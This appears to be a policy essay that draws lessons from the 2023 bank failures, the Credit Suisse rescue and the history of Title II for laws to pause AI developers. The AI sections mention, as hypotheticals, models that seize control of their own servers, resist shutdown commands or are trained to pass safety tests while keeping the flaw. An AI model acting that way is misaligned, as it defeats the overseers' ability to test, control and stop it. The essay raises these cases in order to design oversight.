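Yellen was able to sign 36 minutes after the FDIC's board finished because agency staff had exchanged drafts all weekend. But the three approvals were less independent than they look on paper, since the agencies had shared evidence and written their arguments together.

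A sale might have made the exception unnecessary, but the FDIC received only one valid bid for Silicon Valley Bank, and that bid failed the least-cost test. Two other bidders lacked their boards' approval, and their offers would have failed the test too. In December 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan for its own failure. The plan named no potential buyers, and FDIC staff were still reviewing it in March. Their preliminary view was that it was not thorough. Signature's first plan was not due until June.

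Supervisors had acted much more slowly than the officials who met that weekend. The FDIC rated Signature's overall condition "satisfactory" every year from 2018 to 2021. It cut the bank to the lowest rating on 11 March 2023, the day before New York's regulator closed it.

#### The case for protecting everyone

The agencies justified the exception mostly by the risk to other banks. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), the review that the law requires after each use of the exception, the agencies reasoned that if uninsured depositors lost money, depositors elsewhere would withdraw theirs, and banks short of cash would lend less. They also reasoned that businesses would be unable to reach their accounts, investors would lose confidence in similar banks, and the wider economy would suffer.

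Officials had some direct evidence for the early links in this chain. Several banks with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to meet withdrawals on Friday. Some companies with money stuck in Silicon Valley Bank had sold their claims that day for 90 cents on the dollar to pay their staff. Payroll firms that used the bank were also late paying employees of companies that had no account there. The later links, such as higher unemployment, were forecasts based on theory and earlier crises.

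Federal Reserve staff also considered only partly protecting uninsured depositors. They thought this would help somewhat, but that any material loss would still do significant damage. That evening, the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC promised depositors access to all their money on Monday (*Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023). Shareholders and certain unsecured creditors got no protection.

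#### The lending program

The Bank Term Funding Program offered the other banks loans of up to a year. Any federally insured bank, savings association or credit union in sound condition could borrow, as could American branches of foreign banks that met the same standard. Borrowers had to pledge safe securities, such as Treasury bonds, that they had owned on 12 March, so they could not buy bonds afterwards to borrow against them.

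Unusually, the Federal Reserve valued the collateral at par, meaning its face value. Interest rates had risen sharply, which lowered the market value of older bonds. Suppose a bank held bonds with a face value of $100 million that would sell for only $85 million. Selling them to repay depositors would turn a $15 million paper loss into a real one and might frighten more depositors. Under the program, the bank could borrow the full $100 million and keep the bonds.

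This stretches the idea of a secured loan, because if the bank in the example failed, the Federal Reserve would hold $85 million of bonds against a $100 million debt. It could claim the difference from the bank's other assets, and the Treasury pledged $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. Staff concluded that with that support, even widespread defaults would not cost the Federal Reserve money. In 2008 officials said that Lehman lacked enough collateral for a rescue loan. In 2023 the Federal Reserve lent more than the collateral would sell for, although this collateral was far safer than Lehman's, with no real risk of default.

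Lending reached $79 billion on 5 April 2023 but peaked at $167.77 billion on 24 January 2024, long after the panic had ended (Banerjee and Villaluz 2024). Most of the delay was due to the interest rate on the loans, which the Federal Reserve had set 0.1 percentage points above a market rate that reflects investors' expectations for overnight interest rates over the coming year. When investors began to expect cuts, the loan rate fell below what the Federal Reserve paid banks on their deposits with it. A bank that borrowed $1 billion at 4.9 percent and redeposited it at 5.4 percent would have earned $5 million a year at no risk.

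Some banks did this on a large scale, as Brookings explains. The Federal Reserve ended the trade in late January 2024 by setting a floor under the rate, and new borrowing largely stopped, Bloomberg reported. The program stopped lending on schedule on 11 March 2024. By 31 March 2025 no loans were outstanding, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

The staff memo had argued that the rate was a penalty because it was probably well above what banks paid on the deposits most likely to be withdrawn. That argument was reasonable in March 2023 but wrong by the end of the year. A statutory time limit can easily become the normal length of a program. The Board had to review this one every six months and could have ended it early, but it did not change even the rate until the last two months.

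#### The cost and who paid it

The FDIC estimated in November 2023 that protecting the uninsured depositors had cost $16.3 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023). By March 2024 it had raised the estimate to $19.2 billion, out of a total loss of $22.5 billion on the two banks. At the end of September 2025 the estimate was $16.7 billion.

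The law makes other banks repay this money through a special assessment. The FDIC can consider who benefited, so it exempted all banks with less than $5 billion in assets and charged the 110 banks with more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits. Each paid $3.36 million a quarter for every $10 billion of uninsured deposits that counted towards the charge. The agency planned eight quarterly payments and had collected $14.7 billion by the end of 2025. Because the first seven payments would nearly cover the loss, the FDIC (2025) reduced the eighth to $2.97 million per $10 billion. It will credit banks if it has collected too much.

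The agencies had promised that taxpayers would bear none of the losses, and they kept that promise as far as the insurance fund is concerned. But the banks that covered the losses had not caused the failures, and neither failed bank had paid premiums large enough to insure all its deposits. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the FDIC had explicitly insured every deposit, banks including these two would have paid for that coverage in advance.

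### Did the limits hold?

GAO found that the rescue probably helped. Deposits at banks outside the largest 25 fell for two weeks after 8 March and then began to recover. The cost of insuring regional banks' debt kept rising until the end of the month, so confidence did not return immediately. GAO could not determine what would have happened without the exception, or separate its effect from that of the lending program announced at the same time.

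Officials obeyed the wording of both powers, since both banks were in receivership and thousands of institutions could use the lending program. Critics can still object that the two powers together came close to something Congress had put beyond officials' authority in 2010. The exception could not protect depositors at banks that were still open. But few people had thought that either failed bank, the country's 16th and 29th largest, was too big to fail. Once officials had protected all of their depositors, depositors at similar banks could reasonably expect the same treatment, and the lending program gave those banks the cash to pay anyone who doubted it and withdrew their money.

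That expectation creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A company with $50 million in one bank has less reason to check the bank's health if it expects officials to protect its deposits. Smaller banks object that large depositors may assume officials would use the exception only for a bigger bank.

The Congressional Research Service draws a more favourable conclusion about section 13(3), noting that Dodd-Frank's tighter conditions did not stop the Federal Reserve from acting aggressively in 2020 or quickly in 2023. That will reassure anyone worried about slow government, but people more concerned about unchecked power will wonder what the conditions prevented. Arguably, they stopped the Federal Reserve from using section 13(3) to lend to a named failing firm, as it had with AIG. The limits on purpose were weaker, because officials could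 give a broad purpose to a program prompted by the troubles of a few banks.

### One firm or the whole industry

When officials act on a single firm, they can examine its accounts closely and match the remedy to the problem, but this also makes favouritism more likely. Over the weekend of 10–12 March, Treasury staff met representatives of the venture capital industry, whose companies held much of the money in Silicon Valley Bank, to discuss what losses would mean for uninsured depositors. Officials needed that information and also spoke to asset managers and other market participants, but customers of a small rural bank would have found it much harder to get a meeting.

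With an industry-wide program, officials don't have to choose among firms. Every sound bank could borrow on the same terms, whatever its political connections. But officials also helped banks that had no problem, and by January 2024 some of them were borrowing only to make a profit.

Rescuing one firm draws complaints from its rivals, whereas halting one AI developer would draw complaints from that developer and benefit its rivals. In the week that Silicon Valley Bank failed, smaller banks lost deposits while the 25 largest gained them. A halted developer's customers could likewise move to its competitors, which may be selling models with similar abilities. The public would then be little safer, and the developer that had reported its problem would have lost its lead. When the order ended, it might cut short its safety testing to catch up.

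A general pause would not change who is ahead, at least among companies that obey it. Developers willing to stop if their rivals stopped too might welcome one. But it would also halt companies whose models posed no danger, including any that had spent more on safeguards, so developers would have less reason to be careful. And an American pause would not bind a developer in China.

Whether to pause one developer or all of them depends largely on how likely other models are to share the danger. Suppose testers find that one of five competing models can take control of the servers it runs on. A week's pause costs each developer $100 million, and leaving a rival's model running for that week causes an expected $4 billion of harm if it has the same flaw. Pausing the rival is then worthwhile if the chance that its model shares the flaw is above 2.5 percent. At 1 percent, the pause prevents $40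 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. At 5 percent, it prevents $200 million.

Officials could not measure such a probability exactly, but they could ask what caused the flaw. If the developer had set up its own systems incorrectly, the chance that its four rivals had done the same might be small. If the flaw came from a training method that all five used, the chance might be well above half. Regulators made a similar check in 2023 when they looked for other banks with many uninsured deposits and large unrealized losses on bonds.

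### The Sanders-Casar bill

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are designed to apply to one developer at a time. The most prominent proposal for a general pause comes from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office.

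*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes the two main parts of their bill. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and it would pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke or evaded the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

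| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding that one developer's activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk | None; the pause would follow from the law itself |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Congress, by passing the bill; then the new agency |
| Permitted acts | Suspend or restrict a particular model | Pause all advanced development; ban and destroy superintelligence |
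| Review | Commerce hearing, then a federal court | None described in the summary |
| End date | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | When the agency has its rules and reviews in place |

The Sanders-Casar pause is not a standby power as defined here, because nobody would have to find that an emergency existed. Congress would have decided that in advance for every developer, so a Secretary could not single out a disfavoured company or refuse to act against a favoured one. A developer would also have no chance to argue that its own model is safe, at least until the agency starts reviewing models.

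The pause could last too long or end too soon. The summary sets no deadline for creating the agency, so a President could prolong the pause indefinitely by never nominating anyone to lead it. A President who disliked the pause could appoint a head who would approve weak rules within weeks. Section 13(3) has a better rule, under which a program ends after a year unless officials find that the emergency continues.

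The definitions would also need work. In the summary, superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify. The press release sets a higher bar, describing systems that "surpass human intelligence". It also lists systems that can resist shutdown commands among those the bill would ban, whereas under the summary the agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A developer whose model had resisted a shutdown command would need to know whether to repair the model or destroy it.

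Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get in Congress. But Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should stop for a time.

The sponsors' best argument, made in their release, is that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. A company that keeps such a promise alone gives its rivals an advantage, so it has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are adequate. A legal pause on all companies would remove that reason within the United States. For other countries, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but both could take years to have an effect.

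### From a single order to a general pause

A halt law could include both responses and a rule for moving from one to the other. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule. The Secretary could approximate a general pause by issuing separate orders to several developers, but would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk for each one. Because of section 8's exclusivity rule, a general pause would need either new wording in that section or another law that expressly refers to it.

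The process would naturally start with an order from the Secretary halting one firm's model. Officials could then have a week or two to test comparable models for the same flaw. A general pause would become available if they found the flaw in models from at least two unrelated developers, or could show that it came from a method most developers use. This test would be stricter than in 2023, when regulators acted on early signs of trouble at other banks. A stricter test is reasonable for AI because officials could halt any second dangerous model with its own order in the meantime.

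Officials would then have to define whom the pause covers. The minimum of five eligible firms used in finance would work badly, since fewer than five companies may have models with the ability in question. The ban on programs designed around particular companies is more useful. A pause should cover every developer above some measurable line, such as a result on a named test or an amount of computing power, and officials should have to explain their choice of line. Otherwise they could draw it just above a favoured company's latest model. A cut-off date, like the one for collateral in the 2023 program, would stop developers from rushing out a new model between the first rumours and the order.

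A general pause should also need more approvals than an order against one developer. The Commerce Secretary might act alone against one developer for 45 days, but need two other agencies to agree before stopping an industry. The March 2023 timetable suggests the agencies could reach agreement in a weekend if their staff had worked together beforehand.

Congress should probably have to vote to extend the pause beyond about 60 days, just as it must vote before the FDIC can guarantee the debts of open banks. In 2020 Congress could end lending programs by taking back their money, but it could not end an AI pause that way, because a pause costs the government very little. Requiring a vote to continue puts the burden of winning that vote on those who want the pause. However, Congress might fail to act for unrelated reasons, as the House did when it first rejected the bank rescue in 2008. Keeping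 the single-firm orders in force after a general pause lapsed would limit the damage, because the models already known to be dangerous would stay off.

Finally, developers should be able to leave the pause one at a time. Once officials had a test for the shared flaw, any company whose model passed could resume work, so the pause would gradually narrow to the firms whose models had the flaw. This would reward careful developers and give the others a reason to fix their models quickly. It would also depend heavily on the test. The penalty rate of 2023 stopped working when markets changed, and a test could similarly fail if developers trained their models to pass it without removing the flaw. Officials would need to keep some of the test's contents secret and replace them regularly.

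## Credit Suisse and the international standard for failing banks

An American order to halt one AI developer, or all of them, might not reach a copy of a model running abroad. Bank regulators had a similar problem after 2008, because a large bank operates in many countries and each can seize the bank's assets within its borders. In 2011 they agreed on an international standard for failing financial firms. In March 2023 Credit Suisse became the first globally important bank to collapse since the standard was agreed, and Swiss officials set aside the plan they had prepared for it.

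### The Key Attributes

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. Its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* describes twelve features that every country's system should have. The FSB adopted them in October 2011, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed them the next month.

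Many of the powers on the list, such as replacing managers and setting up a bridge company, resemble those in Title II. Officials should also be able to carry out a "bail-in", which means cancelling a firm's debts or turning them into shares. They should be able to step in once a firm is unlikely to survive, before it is insolvent. As in Title II, shareholders should bear losses first.

The standard also covers contracts, lawsuits and foreign branches in some detail:

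- **Stays.** A firm's contract partners should not be able to cancel merely because officials have stepped in. Where the law does allow this, officials should be able to suspend the right for a period "strictly limited in time", for example two business days. Partners can still cancel for other reasons, such as a missed payment.
- **Compensation.** The law should not let courts block or reverse what officials did in good faith and within their legal powers. It should instead provide for "redress by awarding compensation, if justified". Creditors should get at least what liquidation would have paid, as under the American rule.
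- **Foreign branches.** A host country should have powers over local branches of foreign banks. It can use them to help the bank's home country, for instance by ordering the transfer of local property to a bridge company set up there. In exceptional cases it can act alone, if the home country does nothing or neglects the host's financial stability, but it should notify and consult the home country first.

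Countries should also have a fast procedure for giving legal effect to one another's measures, provided the home country treats creditors fairly. A seizure in one country should not automatically trigger action in another.

Each of the largest banks has a crisis management group of supervisors, central banks, finance ministries and other authorities from its home country and main host countries. The group's members agree in advance on how they will share information, and senior officials review the bank's resolution plan at least once a year. The bank should be able to produce essential information quickly, for example within 24 hours.

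### How far countries have complied

The FSB cannot punish a country that ignores the standard, so it relies on peer review and published progress reports. Every two years, each large bank's home authority assesses whether the bank could be wound down and discusses the results with the crisis management group. Foreign officials can then object, but the home authority is still assessing its own work.

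According to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), most countries have brought their laws into line with the standard, though members' self-assessments still show gaps. The latest round covered 29 banks. The FSB now thinks the main weakness is in carrying out the rules and names two persistent problems: finding cash for a bank in resolution and completing a bail-in across borders.

Some of the 29 banks have cut the time they need to report their liquidity to less than two days, but that is still too slow for a run like Silicon Valley Bank's.

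The FSB found that the crisis management groups generally communicated well during the 2023 failures. Countries outside a bank's group had more trouble getting timely information, partly because officials had to arrange confidentiality protections during the crisis, though the channels they had set up beforehand worked.

### The rescue of Credit Suisse

On 15 March 2023, the Swiss regulator FINMA and the Swiss National Bank said that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements, and the central bank offered it emergency cash. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, issued an emergency ordinance on liquidity support the next day. By the end of March the bank had drawn 168 billion Swiss francs, which it later repaid in full, according to Moneycab's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*.

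On Sunday 19 March, officials announced that UBS, a larger Swiss bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The government supported the sale with a guarantee against 9 billion francs of losses and a liquidity backstop of up to 100 billion francs, as Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reports. UBS later ended both.

That same Sunday, the Federal Council added Article 5a to its ordinance, authorizing FINMA to order a bank to write off part of its capital. FINMA immediately used this power to wipe out Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. AT1 bonds pay interest in normal times, but the bank can cancel them or convert them into shares in a crisis defined by the contract.

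The bondholders were angry partly because shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received compensation in the takeover. A bail-in under the Key Attributes would have followed that order, but Swiss officials arranged a sale instead of putting the bank into resolution.

FINMA (2025) describes the write-down as part of a package to stabilize Credit Suisse through the merger, which needed extraordinary state support. The Swiss authorities also argue that investors should have known the terms of the bonds.

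The existing resolution plan depended on a bail-in, which posed a legal problem in the United States because American investors held some of the bonds. Hill quotes the FSB's 2023 review, in which staff of the American securities regulator warned of "legal challenges relating to US securities laws in executing a bail-in". He concludes that such doubts could call an entire resolution into question. The FSB has since set up a task force on cross-border bail-ins, chaired by an FDIC official. The staff's warning makes the Swiss preference for a sale easier to understand but does not prove that a bail-in would have failed.

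### The bond litigation

About 3,000 investors challenged the write-down in roughly 360 cases. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, FINMA argued that its decree was a political act of state security that no court could review. The Federal Administrative Court rejected that argument and revoked the decree on 1 October 2025 in a test case.

The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) gives two main reasons. First, the event that would have allowed Credit Suisse to cancel the bonds had not occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements and the state's support provided cash without directly affecting its capital. Officials had said much the same about its capital four days before the write-down.

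The court also held that such a serious interference with property needed a clear basis in law. It found the existing banking statute too vague and Article 5a unconstitutional in several respects. The court has not decided whether to restore the bonds, and it has suspended the other cases until the test case is final.

FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which put the ruling on hold. The bonds therefore remain worthless for now, as Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026. Meanwhile, the court has decided two other cases from the same rescue in the government's favour.

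| Swiss measure | Main legal basis | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing off the AT1 bonds | Partly a clause the government wrote the same day | A lower court revoked it; appeal pending |
| Cutting senior bankers' bonuses | Article 10a of the Banking Act, which predates the crisis | The Supreme Court upheld it |
| The emergency measures that a shareholder blamed for his losses | The government's emergency powers | The Supreme Court rejected his claim for damages |

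In the shareholder's case, the court found that the conditions for using emergency law had existed, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). That helps the government but does not settle whether this use of emergency law was valid. Bondholders can accept that an emergency existed and still argue that the government needed a clearer statute to take their property.

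The bonus case better illustrates why it helps to write powers in advance. Article 10a requires the government to restrict bonuses at a large bank that receives state aid. The finance ministry cancelled unpaid bonuses for the executive board and cut those of the next two levels of managers by 50 and 25 percent. A lower court had ruled that the government could only postpone the payments, because the article allows measures "for the duration" of the support. The Supreme Court read those words as limiting when the government may act, not how long its measures last. It relied partly on the government's original explanation of the law to parliament, which mentioned cancelling bonuses.

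Even with a statute written in advance, officials had to wait more than three years for a final answer about one phrase. A law for halting AI developers could avoid a similar dispute by stating separately when officials may issue an order and when the order ends.

Investors have also sued Switzerland abroad, but in July 2026 an American appeals court confirmed that it was immune from a lawsuit over about $370 million of claims because it had acted as a regulator, not a market participant. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reports that a group of Japanese investors has instead brought an arbitration claim under an investment treaty. Foreign investors in a halted AI developer might also be blocked by immunity in their own courts and turn to treaties.

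In October 2026 a New York court confirmed an arbitration ruling against two former Credit Suisse managers, whose bonuses were tied to the AT1 bonds. AWP's *UBS gewinnt US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager* reports that the arbitrators had rejected the argument that, because the bank met its capital requirements, FINMA lacked a legal basis. The Swiss administrative court had accepted a very similar argument a year earlier.

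### Did the standard fail?

The case against the standard is that officials spent more than a decade preparing for the failure of a bank like Credit Suisse, then handled it differently when it came. They used public guarantees that the standard was meant to make unnecessary, reversed the usual order of losses, and wrote part of the law on the day they needed it. Banks had also been sold over a weekend before the standard existed, as Merrill Lynch was in 2008.

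Preparation did help in some ways. Regulators introduced AT1 bonds after the 2008 crisis so that investors would absorb losses, and Swiss officials were able to cancel 16.5 billion francs of these bonds. The crisis management group gave the officials established contacts abroad. It is much harder to tell whether these preparations made the sale possible or only easier.

The most convincing explanation is that Switzerland thoroughly prepared one route and then took another. The Key Attributes already include the power to sell a failing firm without its shareholders' consent. But according to trend's *UBS Fortschritte beim Abwicklungsplan 2025*, FINMA was still asking in 2026 for a legally secure way to order the sale of an entire bank, or to close one through several partial sales. It wants these options so that officials can avoid using emergency law next time. The Swiss government has proposed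 them as part of a wider reform that would also raise capital requirements and let FINMA intervene earlier.

Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI. A government might rehearse a complete shutdown of one developer's model and then find that hospitals depend on the model too heavily for it to be turned off. If the law provides only for a complete shutdown, officials would have to improvise a partial restriction. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by allowing partial orders.

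### Halting a model in several countries

An international standard for AI halts could start with a common list of powers. Each country would need the power to order a developer, or a cloud company that runs its models, to stop running a named model in that country. It would also need powers to secure the model's weights, preserve records of what the model did, and exempt essential users. Without these powers, an official who wanted to help enforce another country's halt might have no legal way to do so.

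A standing group for each large developer would be at least as useful. For an American developer, it could include the Commerce Department and authorities from the countries that host its data centres or depend most on its models. Under a rule borrowed from the standard, the group could require the developer to show within 24 hours where each model is running. Members could also agree beforehand on who may see sensitive test results, so they would not have to negotiate confidentiality during an emergency, as some bank regulators did in 2023.

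Recognition would let one country's order take effect in another without a new investigation. The condition of fair treatment is worth copying, because foreign governments would have had little reason to enforce the June 2026 export-control order, which cut off foreigners but in principle left Americans with access. An order that stopped the same dangerous use everywhere would be easier to support. Host countries should still be able to delay enforcement briefly where a sudden halt would endanger patients or disrupt power supplies.

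The banking standard's preference for compensation over reversal would work badly for halting an AI developer. A court cannot easily separate Credit Suisse from UBS years after the merger, but it can lift an unlawful halt. If it does, other countries should stop enforcing the halt too.

#### Why governments might refuse

When a large bank fails, other countries usually want an orderly outcome because their own banks and depositors could suffer. A country with a competing AI industry, however, could gain if a foreign developer had to stop.

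Even a country with no AI developer might prefer to keep a foreign model running. Suppose the United States halts a model that also runs in a second country's data centres. Keeping it running there for the length of the order would earn the second country $1 billion. The model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 billion, and a tenth of the damage would fall on the second country. The expected harm to the world is $2 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion gain, so the model should stop. But the second country's expected loss is only $200 million. It would stop the model out of self-interest only if the chance of disaster were above 10 percent.

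Cooperation should therefore be easiest when every government expects to be harmed, as with a model that could help someone start a pandemic. It would be harder for a model whose main danger is that it could break into one country's computer networks, since a rival government might want that ability. Sharing evidence of the danger could also help the rival acquire the ability.

Model weights can be copied, which creates a problem that bank regulators do not have. A bank loan cannot be in two countries at once, and a foreign branch needs a licence and access to payment systems, which officials can take away. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. International recognition would work against cloud companies and other known operators, but not against thieves who keep their copy secret or have a government's protection. It would also do little about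 open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded.

No international body for AI has the FSB's standing. The FSB cannot compel anyone, but its members are the authorities that supervise banks, and they can change how they do it. A new AI body could copy the FSB's peer reviews fairly quickly. Agreeing on how to test a model would take longer, and countries would be reluctant to enforce one another's orders until they trusted one another's tests.

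### Common ground with China

Any international arrangement would be much weaker without China, which has its own leading AI developers. The Chinese government already treats AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

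China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines for companies. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

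Chinese and American officials also share some concerns. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of human control and AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and the FRONTIER Act covers all of these in some form. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is similar to the bill's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. They consider their definition consistent with the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan.

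However, shared definitions do not create a shared power to halt models. The governance framework is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Chinese regulators do have one advantage over American ones. They can often intervene before a model reaches the public, because many providers of public AI services must first register their models and pass a security assessment.

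The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The talks suggest some common interest, but they do not oblige either government to enforce the other's orders. Each would probably suspect that a request to halt one of its developers was an attempt to slow the country down.

A duty to notify would be a more realistic first agreement. When either government halted a model, it would tell the other what kind of danger it had found and whether the cause was likely to affect other developers' models. It could leave out the test details that would help someone reproduce the danger. The other government could then test its own developers' models and decide for itself whether to stop them.

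## Repeal attempts and sixteen years without use

Swiss officials set aside their plan for Credit Suisse, and American officials have never used Title II. House Republicans tried for years to repeal it but failed. Bank regulators have since begun to cut back the planning that a seizure would depend on, and they can do much of that without Congress.

### The campaign for repeal

In *Failing to End “Too Big to Fail”* (2014), Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee argued that Title II made bailouts permanent, because the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury, lend the money to a failed firm and pay some creditors more than others. They also doubted that the FDIC could carry out a seizure, because the small banks it sells over a weekend are very different from a trillion-dollar group with thousands of units around the world, and several such groups might fail at once.

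Both complaints could be right, though they seem to conflict. Officials who began a liquidation and could not finish it might end up paying creditors to keep them calm.

The staff also complained that nobody had explained how the power would work. Spencer Bachus, then the committee's senior Republican, repeatedly asked Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner how the power would have been used on Lehman and at what cost. In April 2010 Geithner called the question about cost "unanswerable". A month after Dodd-Frank became law, he sent a two-page letter that, according to the staff, answered neither question. Geithner could not have known what Lehman's assets would have fetched in a hypothetical sale, but he could have described the steps for using the power.

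House Republican budgets also proposed repeal, partly because it counted as a saving. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that the FDIC will occasionally borrow to seize a firm, and that some of the repayment will come after the ten years a budget covers. Repeal therefore appeared to reduce the deficit, although the power had never cost anything. GlobalCapital's *House Panel Strips Dodd-Frank Of Wind-Down Power* reports that a House committee voted 31 to 26 to remove the power from Dodd-Frank.

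The repeal campaign got furthest in 2017, when the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act. Jeb Hensarling of Texas, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote the bill. It would have repealed Title II and created a bankruptcy process for large financial companies, but the Senate never passed it.

Under the Trump administration, the U.S. Treasury's February 2018 review recommended keeping a narrower Title II for emergencies rather than repealing it outright, and proposed a new Chapter 14 of the bankruptcy code for large financial companies. Hensarling said the recommendation "disappoints", according to the Washington Examiner's *Treasury proposes creating chapter of the bankruptcy code for big banks*. He said Title II "expressly enables taxpayer funded bailouts".

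Three months later Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which loosened Dodd-Frank's rules for many banks but left Title II unchanged. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome opposition, and Republicans held 51 seats, so the sponsors needed Democrats, some of whom were willing to help smaller banks. Repealing Title II in the same bill would probably have lost those votes, and the Treasury had just advised against repeal. Democrats won the House that November.

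Republicans controlled both chambers again in 2025 and 2026 but do not appear to have revived outright repeal. Some instead targeted unused Dodd-Frank powers in general. A discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would require the Treasury Secretary to list them. In the Senate, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a bill to cancel some of the SEC's unused powers. According to Congress.wiki (2025), the bill would end an optional power to impose new requirements on private businesses if the SEC had not begun a rule or issued guidance under it by 1 January 2025. The bill would not affect the FDIC's authority to seize companies.

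### Why Title II survived

Repeal failed because of the Senate's rules, but a Republican Treasury also opposed it, partly because it worried that foreign regulators would impose new requirements on American banks if Title II disappeared. Those requirements would raise the banks' costs, so the firms that could be seized under Title II had a reason to want it kept.

Opponents also had not agreed on a substitute. The Treasury's review cites a proposal from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, and several House and Senate bills, one of which passed the House with broad bipartisan support. All of them relied on bankruptcy, so supporters of outright repeal had to assume that private lenders would finance a failed company during a panic.

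An unused power also does little visible harm. No company had lost its business under Title II, so no angry shareholders were lobbying Congress, and the states in the Big Spring lawsuit could not show an injury. Banks do have one regular burden, planning for their own failure, and regulators have recently done far more to reduce it than Congress has done to change Title II.

### The 2026 cuts to resolution planning

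Large American banking groups may have to write two kinds of living will. Dodd-Frank requires the holding company to explain how it could go through bankruptcy. A separate FDIC rule, first issued in 2011, requires a large insured bank to help the agency plan for the bank's receivership. Both documents show the FDIC how the group works, though neither is a plan for a Title II seizure.

Jonathan Gould (2026), who regulates national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, criticized both the bank-level and holding-company plans in a January speech. He had once drafted such plans himself. He argued that the bank-level plans have no explicit statutory basis and make banks do the FDIC's job. "The business of banking does not include planning for one's failure," he said. He would keep the holding-company plans because the law requires them, but thought one every five to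 ten years would be enough. Officials had not followed the plans for either Silicon Valley Bank or Credit Suisse.

Gould also worried that planning had made the FDIC worse at its job. He cited Ohlrogge's estimate that resolutions had cost at least $45 billion more than necessary over fifteen years. This is weak evidence against the plans, because he dates the rise in costs from the start of the financial crisis, several years before any bank filed a plan. His footnote also supports a different explanation. The FDIC's inspector general found that the plans for large regional banks needed improvement, partly because the agency had suspended filings from 2018 to 2021 and had too few people to review them. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan only three months before it failed.

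Gould's complaint about paperwork is more persuasive. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banking groups, using expectations they had never published. The plans had also become so long, with so many appendices, that he doubted anyone dealing with a failing firm could use them.

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose a lighter resolution planning rule for insured banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The main changes below come from summaries by the accounting firm KPMG (2026) and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (*FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*, 2026).

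| | Existing rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | 48, with at least $50 billion in assets | 32, with at least $100 billion |
| Timing | Cycles that differ by bank, with interim updates | Every three years, with no interim updates |
| Content | Strategy, analysis and operational information | Mainly operational information; more than half of the requirements removed |
| FDIC's review | Whether the submission is credible, with enforcement powers | Whether it complies with the rule in all material respects |

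Hill, the FDIC's chairman, has long argued that a bank's ability to produce current information is more useful than a written plan. A plan might list the bank's key employees, but when the bank fails, the FDIC needs to know who works there that day. He also wants FDIC staff to be better prepared, and the agency has been training people from other divisions to help with a large failure.

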